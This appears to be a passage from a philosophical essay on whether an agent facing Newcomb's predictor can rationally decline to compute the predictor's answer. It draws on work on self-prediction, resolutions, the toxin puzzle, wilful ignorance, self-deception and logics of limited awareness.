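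The philosopher Ellery Eells gave a more general version of this worry in 1984, as Rabinowicz reports in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Eells held that an agent learns by introspection, while deliberating, how likely it is to choose each option. As it learns this, the choice itself provides less and less further evidence about what is in the box. The value of one-boxing as news therefore falls towards its value as a cause, and an evidential agent ends up taking both boxes, as a causal agent would. If Eells is right, an agent that knows its own mind well enough gains nothing by leaving the predictor's program alone. Rabinowicz adds that Howard Sobel criticised this account.

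Whether self-knowledge has this effect depends on what the predictor responds to. Suppose that it responds only to the agent's plan and never foresees a late change of mind. An agent that knows it has planned to take one box then knows all that the predictor went by. The chance of a full box is 99% whichever act it now performs, so it takes both. But suppose the predictor foresees a departure from the plan with probability *t*. Then:

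value of taking one box as planned = $990,000

value of departing from the plan = $1,000,000 × (1 − *t*) + $1,000

The agent does better by keeping to its plan whenever *t* is above 0.011, so the predictor needs to foresee only slightly more than one departure in a hundred.

Drescher's predictor probably does much better than this with the departure that matters here, because it reasons from general facts about the agent's design, such as the fact that the agent takes both boxes once it has talked itself into expecting a full one. The predictor would miss accidental slips, but an agent doesn't choose those.

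The difficulty is harder to avoid for an agent that has access to its own program and proves what it will do. Once it has proved that it will take only one box, it has no alternatives left to consider. In ordinary logic a false supposition implies everything, so from "I take both boxes" the agent could derive that the box is full or that it is empty. Designers of proof-searching agents use formal devices to stop them from proving their own action too early.

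Yudkowsky and Soares accept suppositions of this kind. Their agent asks what would follow if its own decision procedure returned a different output, even though that supposition is mathematically false. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of their theory, objects that they do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. It proposes that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in the present problem". One-boxing and two-boxing agents are both possible, so neither supposition is contradictory, and a good predictor will usually have left the box empty for the two-boxing kind. However, the agent must set aside some of what it knows about itself to make this supposition, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agent remains certain throughout which decision theory it follows.

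### Why a causal agent cannot use this escape

A causal agent does not evaluate its acts by these conditional probabilities. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the usual formula:

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · u(*A*, *K*)

Here *A* is an act, and each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The two hypotheses in the box problem are that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. The agent gives each hypothesis a single probability and uses it to evaluate both acts.

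Suppose a causal agent were 95% sure that it would take one box. Its probability that the box is full would be 0.941. Taking one box would be worth $941,000 and taking both $942,000, so it would take both. It would regard the comparison with the student as misleading, because studying helps cause a pass, while declining the $1,000 does nothing to fill the box.

But a causal agent that understands itself knows it would take both boxes even if it abstained. It therefore cannot sincerely plan to take only one, and the probability it assigns to the box being full stays at about 1%.

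A causal agent always favours taking both boxes, whereas it would waver between the two acts in a problem called Death in Damascus. In Rabinowicz's telling, a man wants to avoid Death, who is a good predictor and is waiting for him in one of two places. The more he inclines towards one place, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better the other place looks. With the boxes, taking both always looks $1,000 better, though both acts lose value as the agent becomes less likely to take one box. At even odds of taking one box, the agent values taking one at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. When its chance of taking one box has fallen to 10%, those values are $108,000 and $109,000.

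### How the agent knows what it would do after computing

An evidential agent has a reason to abstain only if it knows that computing would lead it to take both boxes. If it tried to find this out by simulating its computation and subsequent choice in full detail, it would have to work out the answer, because the answer is part of that simulation.

The agent can avoid this by reasoning about each case, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either answer. From only the payoffs and its own way of choosing, it learns that it would take both boxes, without learning which case is real.

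One works out what the predictor does by assuming that it foresees the agent's two-boxing, and what the agent does by assuming that the simulated predictor gives the same output whatever the agent decides. These assumptions are compatible, although a commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post thought they made the problem contradictory. An agent that has computed the predictor's output regards it as settled, and the predictor correctly foresees what an agent with that attitude will do.

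The predictor would fail with an agent that always did the opposite of what it found. The agent would take both boxes if the answer were "one box" and one if the answer were "two boxes", so neither answer could be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims more generally that if an agent is free to choose, its act cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent leaves nothing to chance. An agent that takes both boxes *because* it has predicted that it will take one likewise makes its own prediction false. It had no good grounds for the prediction, since it was going to react to it this way.

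Reasoning about cases still gives the agent much of what the predictor uses. Like the agent, the predictor can work out that an agent who computes the answer would take both boxes. It then has to establish whether this agent will compute the answer and, if not, what it will take. Once the agent has decided to abstain and take one box, it can complete the same argument and conclude that the answer is "one box". One might say that it has then computed the answer by a shortcut.

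Unlike a run of the program, the shortcut relies on the premise "I will abstain and take one box", which the agent has only because it has made that decision. If the agent starts to reconsider, it can no longer rely on the premise, so it loses its grounds for expecting a full box. An agent that has run the program can reconsider without losing the answer.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

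All this assumes that an agent can give a probability to its own choice while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi denied this, and coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the weak version, an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong version it gives them no probabilities at all.

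Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the strong version with two arguments. The simpler one is that a person doesn't need probabilities for her own acts, because she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. The other is that a person's probability for an event should show in the odds at which she will bet on it, but the odds don't matter when she is betting on her own act. For example, the abstaining agent prefers one box by $979,000, so a side bet on its taking both would change its mind if the net gain exceeded $979,000 and not otherwise, whatever the odds.

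Spohn allows that people call their own acts unlikely. He might say, for example, that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, and he thinks the remark is out of place once he has to decide what to wear.

The ban also extends to the contents of the box. Spohn points out that if an event depends on an act, a probability for the event implies a probability for the act. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

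P(one-boxing) = (P(full) − 0.01) / 0.98

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.941 to the box being full is therefore committed to a probability of 0.95 that it will take one box. If it is not allowed to assign a probability to its own choice, it cannot assign that probability to the box being full either.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument, restated here with the boxes. Offer the abstaining agent a side bet that pays $100 if it takes one box. It can accept the bet and then take one box, so it should be willing to pay up to $100 for the bet. If its betting odds measure its probabilities, it must be certain that it will take one box. But for Levi, an act an agent is certain not to perform is not one of its options. The same argument works whenever an agent prefers one act to another, so only the best acts would ever be available, and a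 theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their options. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation, though he does not call them incoherent in themselves.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent willing to do two things together may not be willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that doubts whether it will take one box may refuse to pay $100 for the bet. Levi answers that accepting the bet and taking one box is, by assumption, a single option for this agent, and that an agent must be sure of carrying out any option it chooses. Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting odds for its options, and concludes that betting odds do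 not always measure probabilities.

If Levi and Spohn are right, the argument from the plan to the answer fails partway through. Levi allows agents to predict their later choices, so an agent deciding whether to compute can predict that it would take both boxes after computing. But it cannot yet predict outright that it will take one box, since that depends on whether it computes, which it is still deciding. It can predict only that it will probably take one box *if* it abstains, which is enough to give it a reason to abstain. When it then chooses between one box and two, it has no probability for taking one, and therefore none for the box being full. So it cannot conclude that the box is probably full before it chooses.

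This protects the agent's ignorance rather too easily. Suppose the agent was 95% sure in the morning, on good evidence, that it would take one box. When it starts to deliberate in the afternoon, it has the same evidence and remembers its reasoning, but it is supposed to assign no probability to taking one box. Rabinowicz asks how the probability can have disappeared. He suggests that a defender of the ban might divide the mind into modules, so that the part that forms beliefs keeps the probability and the part that makes choices has no access to it. In the box case, this protects the agent from one easy deduction by assuming that it can ignore another, when the original question was whether it can ignore an easy deduction.

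Levi also doubts that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, which goes further than the abstaining agent would like. In his description, the predictor's reliability is the probability of the agent's choice given the prediction. To turn this into the probability of the prediction given the choice, one needs an overall probability for each prediction, which brings back probabilities for the choices. For example, a calculation by Rabinowicz implies that an agent that took the predictor to be 99% reliable in both directions would have to give its own one-boxing a probability of exactly one half. But one can avoid this by stating the reliability as the probability of a correct prediction given each choice, as the payoffs above do. Levi accepts theories that rank options by how probable their consequences are given each option, and such a theory favours taking one box here.

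Levi's opponents let the agent keep probabilities for its own choice, so it can be 95% sure of taking one box and 94.1% sure that the box is full. Rabinowicz doubts that such probabilities do any harm, and thinks they may help an agent decide which options deserve serious thought. The box example supports his doubt about harm, because an evidential agent doesn't use the 94.1% to evaluate either act, and a causal agent would take both boxes whatever the figure was.

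Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), argues that the ban would cause trouble well beyond decision theory. If people had no probabilities for their options, the usual ratio formula for conditional probability would break down whenever someone deliberated. The abstaining agent needs a probability that the box is full given that it takes both. If it gets this from the ratio formula, it must give taking both a probability above zero, so a small amount of doubt about its own choice supports its position. An evidential agent that uses the ratio therefore needs the weak version of Levi's claim and cannot accept the strong one.

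James Joyce takes the most positive view of self-prediction. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he rejects Levi's argument because it relies on a mistaken model of how to measure belief. According to Liu and Price, Joyce thinks, as does David Velleman, that a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. If believing "I will decide to do this" makes it true, the belief supplies its own evidence, and the agent may adopt it whatever the earlier evidence suggested. An evidential agent's belief that it will take one box can be self-fulfilling in this way, because the agent then expects the box to be full and has no reason to change its mind. The same belief defeats itself if the agent responds to the expected full box by taking both boxes.

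Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this brings him very close to Levi. What Joyce calls a special kind of belief, Ramsey would call an intention, and on either account the agent settles what it will do by deciding and not by studying itself. If they are right, the two sides differ mainly over words, and neither should let the agent treat "I will take one box" as an independent fact that it could respond to by taking both. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, describes the disputed view in similarly broad terms, as a claim about whether it is rational to consider evidence or predictions about one's own choice.

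Even after computing that the predictor's answer is "one box", a deliberating agent could refuse to treat it as a forecast of its own choice. But the answer is also evidence about what the box contains, and Joyce's principle does not justify ignoring that evidence. Liu and Price imagine someone whose phone assistant uses her past behaviour to assign probabilities to her coming choices. If the predictor had used only those records, she could dismiss the phone's forecast as a guide to her choice and still learn from it whether the box was full.

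Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about its act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to evidential decision theory, and he does not use these ideas to defend one-boxing. So a causal theorist can accept everything said here about self-prediction and still think that the abstaining agent gives up $1,000 for no good reason.

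### Whether the agent's real choice came earlier

Another objection in the comments on Slepnev's post would make the question of abstaining unimportant. When the agent runs the simulation, the simulated agent's decision is already determined, so the real agent's must be too. The real agent's key choice therefore came earlier, and the question becomes what it should have decided then, which is the standard form of Newcomb's problem.

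The objection is right that the predictor responded to something earlier, but it doesn't follow that the agent had already chosen. The result of a calculation is determined before anyone does it, but someone still has to do it to get the result. The agent's deliberation is the calculation that produces its choice. The commenter similarly argued that understanding one's own decision process is not the same as having made up one's mind. If the agent never thought about predictors before it met this one, the earlier "choice" is only a fact about its design, and asking what it should have chosen amounts to asking how its builder should have made it.

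The same program determines which boxes the agent takes and whether it computes, so if the first choice was already settled, the second was too. The objection would then imply that the agent cannot decide to abstain and that deciding to abstain would achieve nothing.

Suppose, though, that the agent did consider the problem beforehand and decided to take one box. That decision helps only if the agent still follows it after seeing the answer. If the agent is free to reconsider, it still has a reason not to compute the answer.

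## Resolutions and wilful ignorance in people

People often refuse to pursue a line of thought when they can guess what they would conclude. Someone who has given up smoking may refuse to consider whether one cigarette would matter, and a patient with worrying symptoms may put off a test. Philosophers have asked when such refusals are reasonable and when they break down. Their answers can help us judge whether an agent can coherently decline to work out the predictor's answer.

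### Holding to a resolution

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton gives a detailed account of how people stick to a decision. For Holton, a resolution is an intention a person forms to defeat desires she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably gives it up because of those desires. Giving up a resolution is sometimes reasonable, though. Someone who resolves on a whim to go two days without water, and is desperately thirsty after one, should drink.

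Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while weighing the options again, and a suspended resolution rarely survives strong temptation. He compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice just to feel the force of the water. But a smoker who is giving up can't put cigarettes out of her mind, because she lights them automatically and has to watch herself to avoid doing so. She needs what Holton calls rehearsal, which means keeping the resolution in mind, and perhaps the reasons for it, without suspending it.

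Rehearsal easily turns into reconsideration. Holton cites a finding that people who dwell on the benefits of holding out can become more likely to give in, unless those benefits are much larger than the benefits of giving in. He also describes Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies did much worse, even when they saw the reward for waiting. Successful children covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap.

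An agent facing the predictor has a particular reason to be wary of rehearsing why it abstains: its reason for abstaining already suggests that the box is full, and the argument for taking both boxes starts from there. A smoker who reminds herself of her health is not also reminded of an argument for smoking.

Holton's example makes refusing to think look easier. You will fail if someone asks you not to think of the number two, but you can easily comply if they ask you not to multiply two large numbers, unless you are so good at arithmetic that the answer comes to you immediately. Long multiplication takes many steps in a fixed order, and you can decline to take them. Holton suggests that revising a resolution is usually like this. The agent can likewise decline to run the predictor's program, but the argument that taking two boxes pays $1,000 more under either answer takes only a couple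 of lines, and the agent already went through it when it decided to abstain.

### When refusing to reconsider is reasonable

Holton defends the habit of not reconsidering resolutions on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who have it do better by their own long-term goals. Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention Holton builds on, raised a difficulty for any such defence. Merely intending to do something cannot create a reason to do it, or people could make any act reasonable by intending it. Holton replies that a resolution gives a person a reason not to reopen the question, though it may count for little once the question is open.

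Holton illustrates the difference with a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the sums wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could stop doing long division, which would be a nuisance but not irrational. Abstaining from the predictor's program resembles the second response. However, the god punishes the calculation itself, whereas the predictor leaves the box empty only for agents whose choice it expects the calculation to change. The agent can therefore calculate correctly and take one box anyway, an option that the people in Holton's example lack.

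For Bratman, the purpose of an intention is to settle a question so that a person can plan around the answer, and she would lose this benefit if she kept reopening it. When she leaves a plan alone without reflecting, Bratman asks whether the habits behind this serve her well over time. When she does stop to think, he asks whether she will later regret keeping to the plan or be glad she did, as someone who turns down a third drink can expect to be in the morning.

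The regret test does not favour the abstaining agent. Suppose it takes one box and finds the million. It now knows the box was full. If it had done the computation, it would have taken both boxes, and by the same reasoning it should now wish it had taken the other $1,000 as well.

Holton disagrees with Bratman about when it is rational to reconsider a resolution, according to a review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Part of the difficulty is that temptation can change what people believe as well as what they want, and not always irrationally. A person who holds firm then seems to act against her own judgement. In the abstract of "Rational Resolve", included in his *Bibliography*, Holton answers that she can rationally leave closed both the question of what she will do and the question of what it would be best to do. Her change of belief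 is then only potential, because she would judge differently if she thought about it but hasn't done so.

### Knowing what reconsidering would yield

This answer is harder to apply to an agent that already knows what it would conclude. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* Holton himself says that non-reconsideration has to be unreflective, because a person deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering.

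Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) discuss two principles. The weaker one forbids forming an intention that you believe you should later reconsider and revise. The stronger one forbids forming an intention that you believe you *would* have reason to revise if you reconsidered it, whether or not you should reconsider. Holton rejects the stronger principle with the case of a ship under attack. The captain's instruments place the attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She could wait, calculate the exact position and fire a single missile, but she needs her attention for further attacks. She decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. She knows that reconsidering would give her a better plan, but she is still right not to reconsider.

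The captain can know this without having reconsidered, because her better plan depends on where the attacker is, which she would still have to work out. Someone who already has every premise of the argument for revising, and finds it convincing, has nothing left to work out. Holton accepts that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should revise, and then not revise. He suggests that reconsidering is usually too involved for people to do by accident, but that doesn't help when the argument is short.

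Whether the abstaining agent is in the captain's position depends on how it evaluates its acts. A causal agent needs no further fact to prefer both boxes, so it has reconsidered as soon as it recalls its reason for that preference. An evidential agent that has not computed the answer lacks a premise it would need to prefer both boxes. If it reconsiders which boxes to take using only what it knows, it still prefers one box, and if it reconsiders whether to compute, it still prefers to abstain.

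Unlike a smoker trying to quit, who has to refuse to reconsider, the evidential agent can think about its reasons as often as it likes, as long as it avoids one particular calculation.

In his later book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to be deflected from doing it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. This is a serious problem for a causal agent that has resolved to take one box, since the extra $1,000 tempts it whenever it thinks about the boxes. An evidential agent is protected because it is not tempted until it has the answer.

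### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which you learn the outcome before you have to act. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

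In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you receive money if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not you then drink it. Once the money has arrived, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and then you don't really intend to. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist, forget the main facts, or arrange an outside penalty for not drinking. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit their intentions, so they cannot form an intention just because they would be paid for it, any more than they can form a belief that way.

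Someone who finds the million in her account is like an agent that has computed "one box". The reward is settled, and following through would only leave her slightly worse off. An evidential agent might therefore try not to look at the account. Suppose the scanner could tell which intentions would last, so that 99% of those who drink had been paid and only 1% of those who don't. Without seeing the balance, the agent would expect $990,000 and a day of illness if it drank, and $10,000 if it refused. It would therefore drink, although it would refuse once it had seen the balance. Kavka also rules this out. You will know by morning whether you have been paid, and any past winners drank less often than past losers, so drinking is no evidence of having been paid.

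David Gauthier defends drinking the toxin even after the money has arrived. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) reconstructs his argument. Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings $1 million and a day of pain, while never forming the intention brings neither, so the first course is better. Taking the money and then changing one's mind would be better still, but Gauthier says nobody can adopt this as a plan, since a person who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. Once she has adopted the better course, she should abandon it only if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. Drinking still leaves her far better off than that, so she should drink.

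The standard objection is that a good plan can contain a bad act. Comparing the two courses shows that it was worth becoming someone who would drink, but not that drinking is better than pouring the toxin away once the money is in the bank. Levy adds that Gauthier judges courses of action by comparing their outcomes, so he needs a reason not to judge the act of drinking the same way, and Levy finds none. Gauthier can reply that people who follow his rule end up richer. His critics grant this but deny that it makes each act under the rule rational.

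If Gauthier is right, the agent with the boxes has no need to abstain when the answer is "one box". It can compute that answer, take one box and get $1,000,000, which is far more than the $1,000 it could have expected without the plan. But if the answer is "two boxes", keeping to one box would leave the agent with nothing, which is less than $1,000, so by his test it should abandon the plan. An agent that applied the test after computing would do whatever the predictor had predicted, and either prediction would be correct. Gauthier's test therefore doesn't by itself ensure that the box is full.

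Holton takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that if you reconsider after receiving the money, you should revise your intention and not drink. It is harder to say whether you should reconsider, because the intention has served its purpose, but the desire to avoid the pain is what you resolved to resist. He thinks a single odd offer could hardly justify a general habit of not reconsidering. But he imagines a world where a god gives the necessities of life only to those who intend to endure pointless suffering afterwards. Parents there would raise their children not to reconsider such intentions, and Holton sees nothing irrational in the resulting habit. Bratman also separates reconsidering from revising, but he does not use the distinction to solve the puzzle, because he is convinced that drinking would be irrational.

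In his lecture notes, Holton raises the same question about Newcomb's problem. People normally face the boxes without an earlier commitment, but he asks whether people who had committed themselves to taking one box would be irrational if they didn't reconsider when the time came. He leaves the question open.

Any plan to learn the answer and then disregard it faces a related objection. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor discusses a person who knows something and therefore intends to ignore any future evidence against it. He replies that new evidence can undermine her knowledge, which would make ignoring it irrational. He also takes the toxin puzzle to show that it is irrational to intend to do what one knows will be irrational. By the same reasoning, an agent that would judge taking two boxes rational after computing the answer cannot rationally plan to compute it and take one box anyway.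 This does not rule out declining to compute, because without the answer the agent judges taking one box best at the time.

### What the wilfully ignorant must suspect

A person who refuses to find something out must have some idea of what she might find. Lynch's *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* begins with Albert Speer, the senior Nazi official, who wrote in his memoirs that a friend had warned him never to accept an invitation to inspect a concentration camp, and that he had asked no questions because he did not want to know. The account is disputed, but Lynch accepts it for the sake of argument. He also invents a patient, Burke, whose symptoms could come from a harmless condition or an incurable one. Burke stays away from the doctor because, if the condition is incurable, he would rather not know.

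According to Lynch, someone wilfully ignorant of a truth must suspect it, and their attitude can be neither stronger nor weaker than suspicion. If Speer had felt sure that the camps were not extermination camps, he would have had nothing to avoid finding out. If he had believed that they were, people would hesitate to call him ignorant, even if his evidence fell short of knowledge. Between these limits, suspicion can still range widely in strength.

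Lynch adds other conditions, several from the legal philosopher Douglas Husak. The suspicion must rest on good evidence, finding out must not be too burdensome, and the person must want to remain ignorant and not just be lazy or incurious. There must also be some reason she ought to know. Lynch would not call a father wilfully ignorant for skipping the part of a trial that describes his daughter's murder.

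Wieland (2017), who offers a rival analysis, begins with a case that is harder for Lynch's lower limit to handle. A slaveholder in ancient times does not know that slavery is wrong. The philosopher Moody-Adams holds that the slaveholder could and should have known, and that her ignorance is wilful. Lynch's condition requires some suspicion, so it excludes the slaveholder if she never had any, however convenient her ignorance. One could reply that her ignorance is culpable without being wilful, a distinction Lynch draws elsewhere in his paper. But a person could also have arranged her own life so that the suspicion never arose.

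The same two possibilities exist for the agent with the boxes. The agent can decide not to run the predictor's program only if it suspects what running it would do. An agent that has never considered running the program has not abstained from running it. That agent may still get the million if the predictor can tell that it will never think of running the program, because getting the million only requires taking one box without running it.

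The agent's suspicion differs from Speer's and Burke's because the agent avoids both possible answers, while each of them fears only one. Burke, for example, would be delighted to hear that his condition was harmless. The agent has to suspect that knowing either answer would change its choice, and it can be certain of that in advance.

The upper limit is more awkward, because the label "wilful ignorance" fits less well as the agent's plan gets firmer. An agent that is evenly divided about what it will do thinks the two answers equally likely, so it has plenty to find out. But the agent that is 95% sure of taking one box is also about 94% sure that the answer is "one box". Most people would call that a belief, and if it is true, the agent is no longer ignorant by Lynch's standard.

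This limit affects the agent's choice much less than it affects the label, because the agent's confidence depends on its plan and would fall if it changed its mind. Speer was afraid of having to question the course he was on, and a firm belief from any source would have made him do so. The agent, by contrast, can hold a firm belief about the answer and still lack the kind of evidence it has reason to avoid.

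### Deceiving oneself on purpose

An agent that had learned too much might try to deceive itself about what it knew. This looks impossible if self-deception works like deceiving someone else, because the agent would have to believe one thing while getting itself to believe the opposite, using a plan it could see through. Such paradoxes have led a minority of philosophers to doubt that self-deception is coherent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*. Others, including Donald Davidson and David Pears, explain it by dividing the mind, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes.

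William Talbott argued in *Intentional Self-Deception in a Single Coherent Self* (1995) that people can deceive themselves intentionally without a divided self. A person may want to believe something whether or not it is true, and may intentionally bias her attention, memory and search for evidence in its favour. She doesn't need to hold contradictory beliefs, but she must have some uncertainty about the matter and care more about having the belief than about being right.

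In *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, Lynch (2017) agrees with views of this kind that people end up deceived through their own intentional actions, but denies that they intend to deceive themselves. A mother might avoid her son's teacher to spare herself an upsetting conversation, and come to believe that he is doing well because she has heard nothing bad. If most cases are like this, they are not evidence that people carry out plans of Talbott's kind, though Talbott's claim that a coherent agent *could* carry one out would still stand.

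The abstaining agent doesn't need a false belief. It only wants to lack an answer, and its belief that the box is probably full may well be true. Talbott's method would also be hard for it to use. Suppose it biased its reasoning to report that the predictor's answer was still uncertain, whatever the answer was. An agent that knew about the bias would learn nothing from the report, because the report would be equally likely under either answer, so if it had already computed "one box", it would go on believing that.

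### An agent that can read its own code

People can carry out a plan of Talbott's kind only if they lose sight of the bias, which forgetting and inattention help them do. An agent that reads its own code would find the instruction that produces the bias and could correct for it. The strategies of Mischel's children also relied on a human limit, since a child who is singing has less attention left for the cookies. An agent with spare computing power can occupy itself with something else while working on the predictor's answer.

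Habits are a less clear case. Holton wants non-reconsideration to come from training that people don't examine at the time, but an agent that can read its code can examine its training at any time. It would drop a habit that is useful only while unexamined. But an evidential agent that examines its rule of not running the predictor will still find the rule worth following, as long as it doesn't run the predictor during the examination.

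The dispute between Gauthier and his critics applies to such an agent without modification, because Kavka's contract forbids forgetting and both sides assume a person who remembers why she formed her intention. Holton's point about long division also carries over, since a program can leave a routine uncalled just as a person can leave a sum undone. His idea of a merely potential belief carries over less clearly. A person's belief can stay potential because drawing the conclusion takes effort and she turns her attention elsewhere, but a logical inductor may come to assign a high probability to the answer "one box" without the agent deciding to think about it.

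## What it means for a fact to be a few steps away

An agent that declines to run the predictor's program lacks only a deduction, unlike a person who leaves an envelope sealed, who lacks evidence. The agent is still ignorant in an ordinary sense, because it can't state the answer or use it to choose its boxes. How easily it could stop being ignorant depends on how much reasoning it needs to reach the answer and how many ways there are to reach it.

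### Holding the premises without the conclusion

The usual logical model of belief cannot represent an agent that has yet to deduce something that follows from its beliefs. In this model, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world it has not ruled out. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so anything that follows from the agent's beliefs is also true in those worlds, and the agent already believes it. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, illustrate it with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture may well follow from the Peano axioms, but a person can accept the axioms without believing the conjecture.

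The computer scientist Hector Levesque responded by distinguishing two kinds of belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds and can use, while its implicit beliefs also include everything that follows from them. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended his logic in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. Their logic of general awareness gives each agent a set of sentences of which it is aware. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is also aware of it. With L for implicit belief, A for awareness and B for explicit belief:

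B*s* = L*s* and A*s*

For a small example, replace the predictor's program with a trivial one that multiplies 17 by 23 and returns "one box" if the product is odd. Suppose the agent is aware of exactly three sentences, all of them true in every world it has not ruled out:

1. *p*: 17 and 23 are both odd.
2. *p* → *q*: if they are both odd, their product is odd.
3. *q* → *o*: if their product is odd, the answer is "one box".

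Then *q* and *o* are also true in all of those worlds, so the agent implicitly believes both. But neither *q* nor *o* is in its awareness set as a separate sentence, so it explicitly believes neither. If it infers *q*, *q* joins the set, and if it then infers *o*, it has the predictor's answer.

The example works only because *o* is missing from the awareness set, but an agent deciding whether to work out *o* is surely thinking about *o*. If thinking about a sentence is enough for awareness, the agent is aware of *o*. Since it also implicitly believes *o*, the definition counts *o* as an explicit belief, although the agent has drawn no inference. Kubono and Tojo (2025) make a similar objection in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, where they point out that the definition can count too much as explicit knowledge when one applies modus ponens, the rule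 for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", within implicit knowledge.

One can avoid this result by taking "aware" to mean that the agent has worked out whether the sentence is true. The formalism permits this, because the awareness set can contain any sentences. But then the logic only represents the fact that the agent hasn't worked out the answer. It doesn't explain how the agent can keep thinking about the question without working it out.

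### Naming the fact one is not deducing

To abstain on purpose, an agent has to identify what it is abstaining from. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* addresses a related problem. In the standard propositional logics of awareness, an agent can know that there are facts it is unaware of only if there is a specific fact that it knows it is unaware of. The paper adds quantifiers, so that an agent can believe "there is a fact I am unaware of" without naming one. Their later paper, *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), also allows an agent to be unsure whether there are any such facts.

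Such a general belief, which is true of every limited reasoner, is too vague to tell the abstaining agent which calculation to avoid. The agent needs a description that picks out the predictor's answer without stating it, such as "the output of this program". It can then believe that the output is either "one box" or "two boxes", that the code determines which, and that it has not worked out the answer. In the awareness logic, such an agent is aware of "*o* or not *o*" but not of either *o* or "not *o*". The logic allows this as long as awareness of a compound sentence doesn't require awareness of its parts. The agent must be unaware of both parts, because a ban on deriving only the true one would give the answer away.

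The phrase "the letter in this envelope" doesn't help anyone read the letter, but "the output of this program" is also a set of instructions for finding the output. If following those instructions takes a billion steps, an agent can consider the description without learning the output. But many people who consider whether 17 × 23 is odd will have the answer before they have decided whether they want it. So an agent can represent a fact without deducing it only if the fact is enough steps away.

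### Three measures of distance

The running time of the predictor's program is the simplest measure of distance, but it can overstate the distance because the program may use a wasteful method. Suppose a program checks whether the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion is even by adding them one at a time, which takes about a trillion additions. An agent that knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can work out in a few lines that the total is half a trillion times one more than a trillion, which is even because half a trillion is even. An agent may be able to take similar shortcuts with Drescher's predictor, because the predictor reasons from general facts about the agent that the agent can also use.

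A better measure counts the steps in the shortest derivation. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, say that premises *n*-entail a conclusion if a reasoner can derive it from them with at most *n* applications of rules from a given set. In the multiplication example, the agent's premises 1-entail *q*, but *o* is two steps away. Once the agent has derived *q*, it can get *o* in one more step, so what lies within reach changes as the agent reasons. If an agent can take ten steps without effort and the predictor's answer is a hundred steps away, the answer stays out of easy reach until the agent has taken ninety of those steps for some other purpose.

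The number of steps also depends on which rules the agent can use. Bjerring and Skipper note that an experienced logician may find an inference trivial that a first-year student does not. A machine with built-in multiplication computes 17 × 23 in one step. If an agent can call the predictor's program as a subroutine and counts the call as one step, the answer is one step away, however long the program runs.

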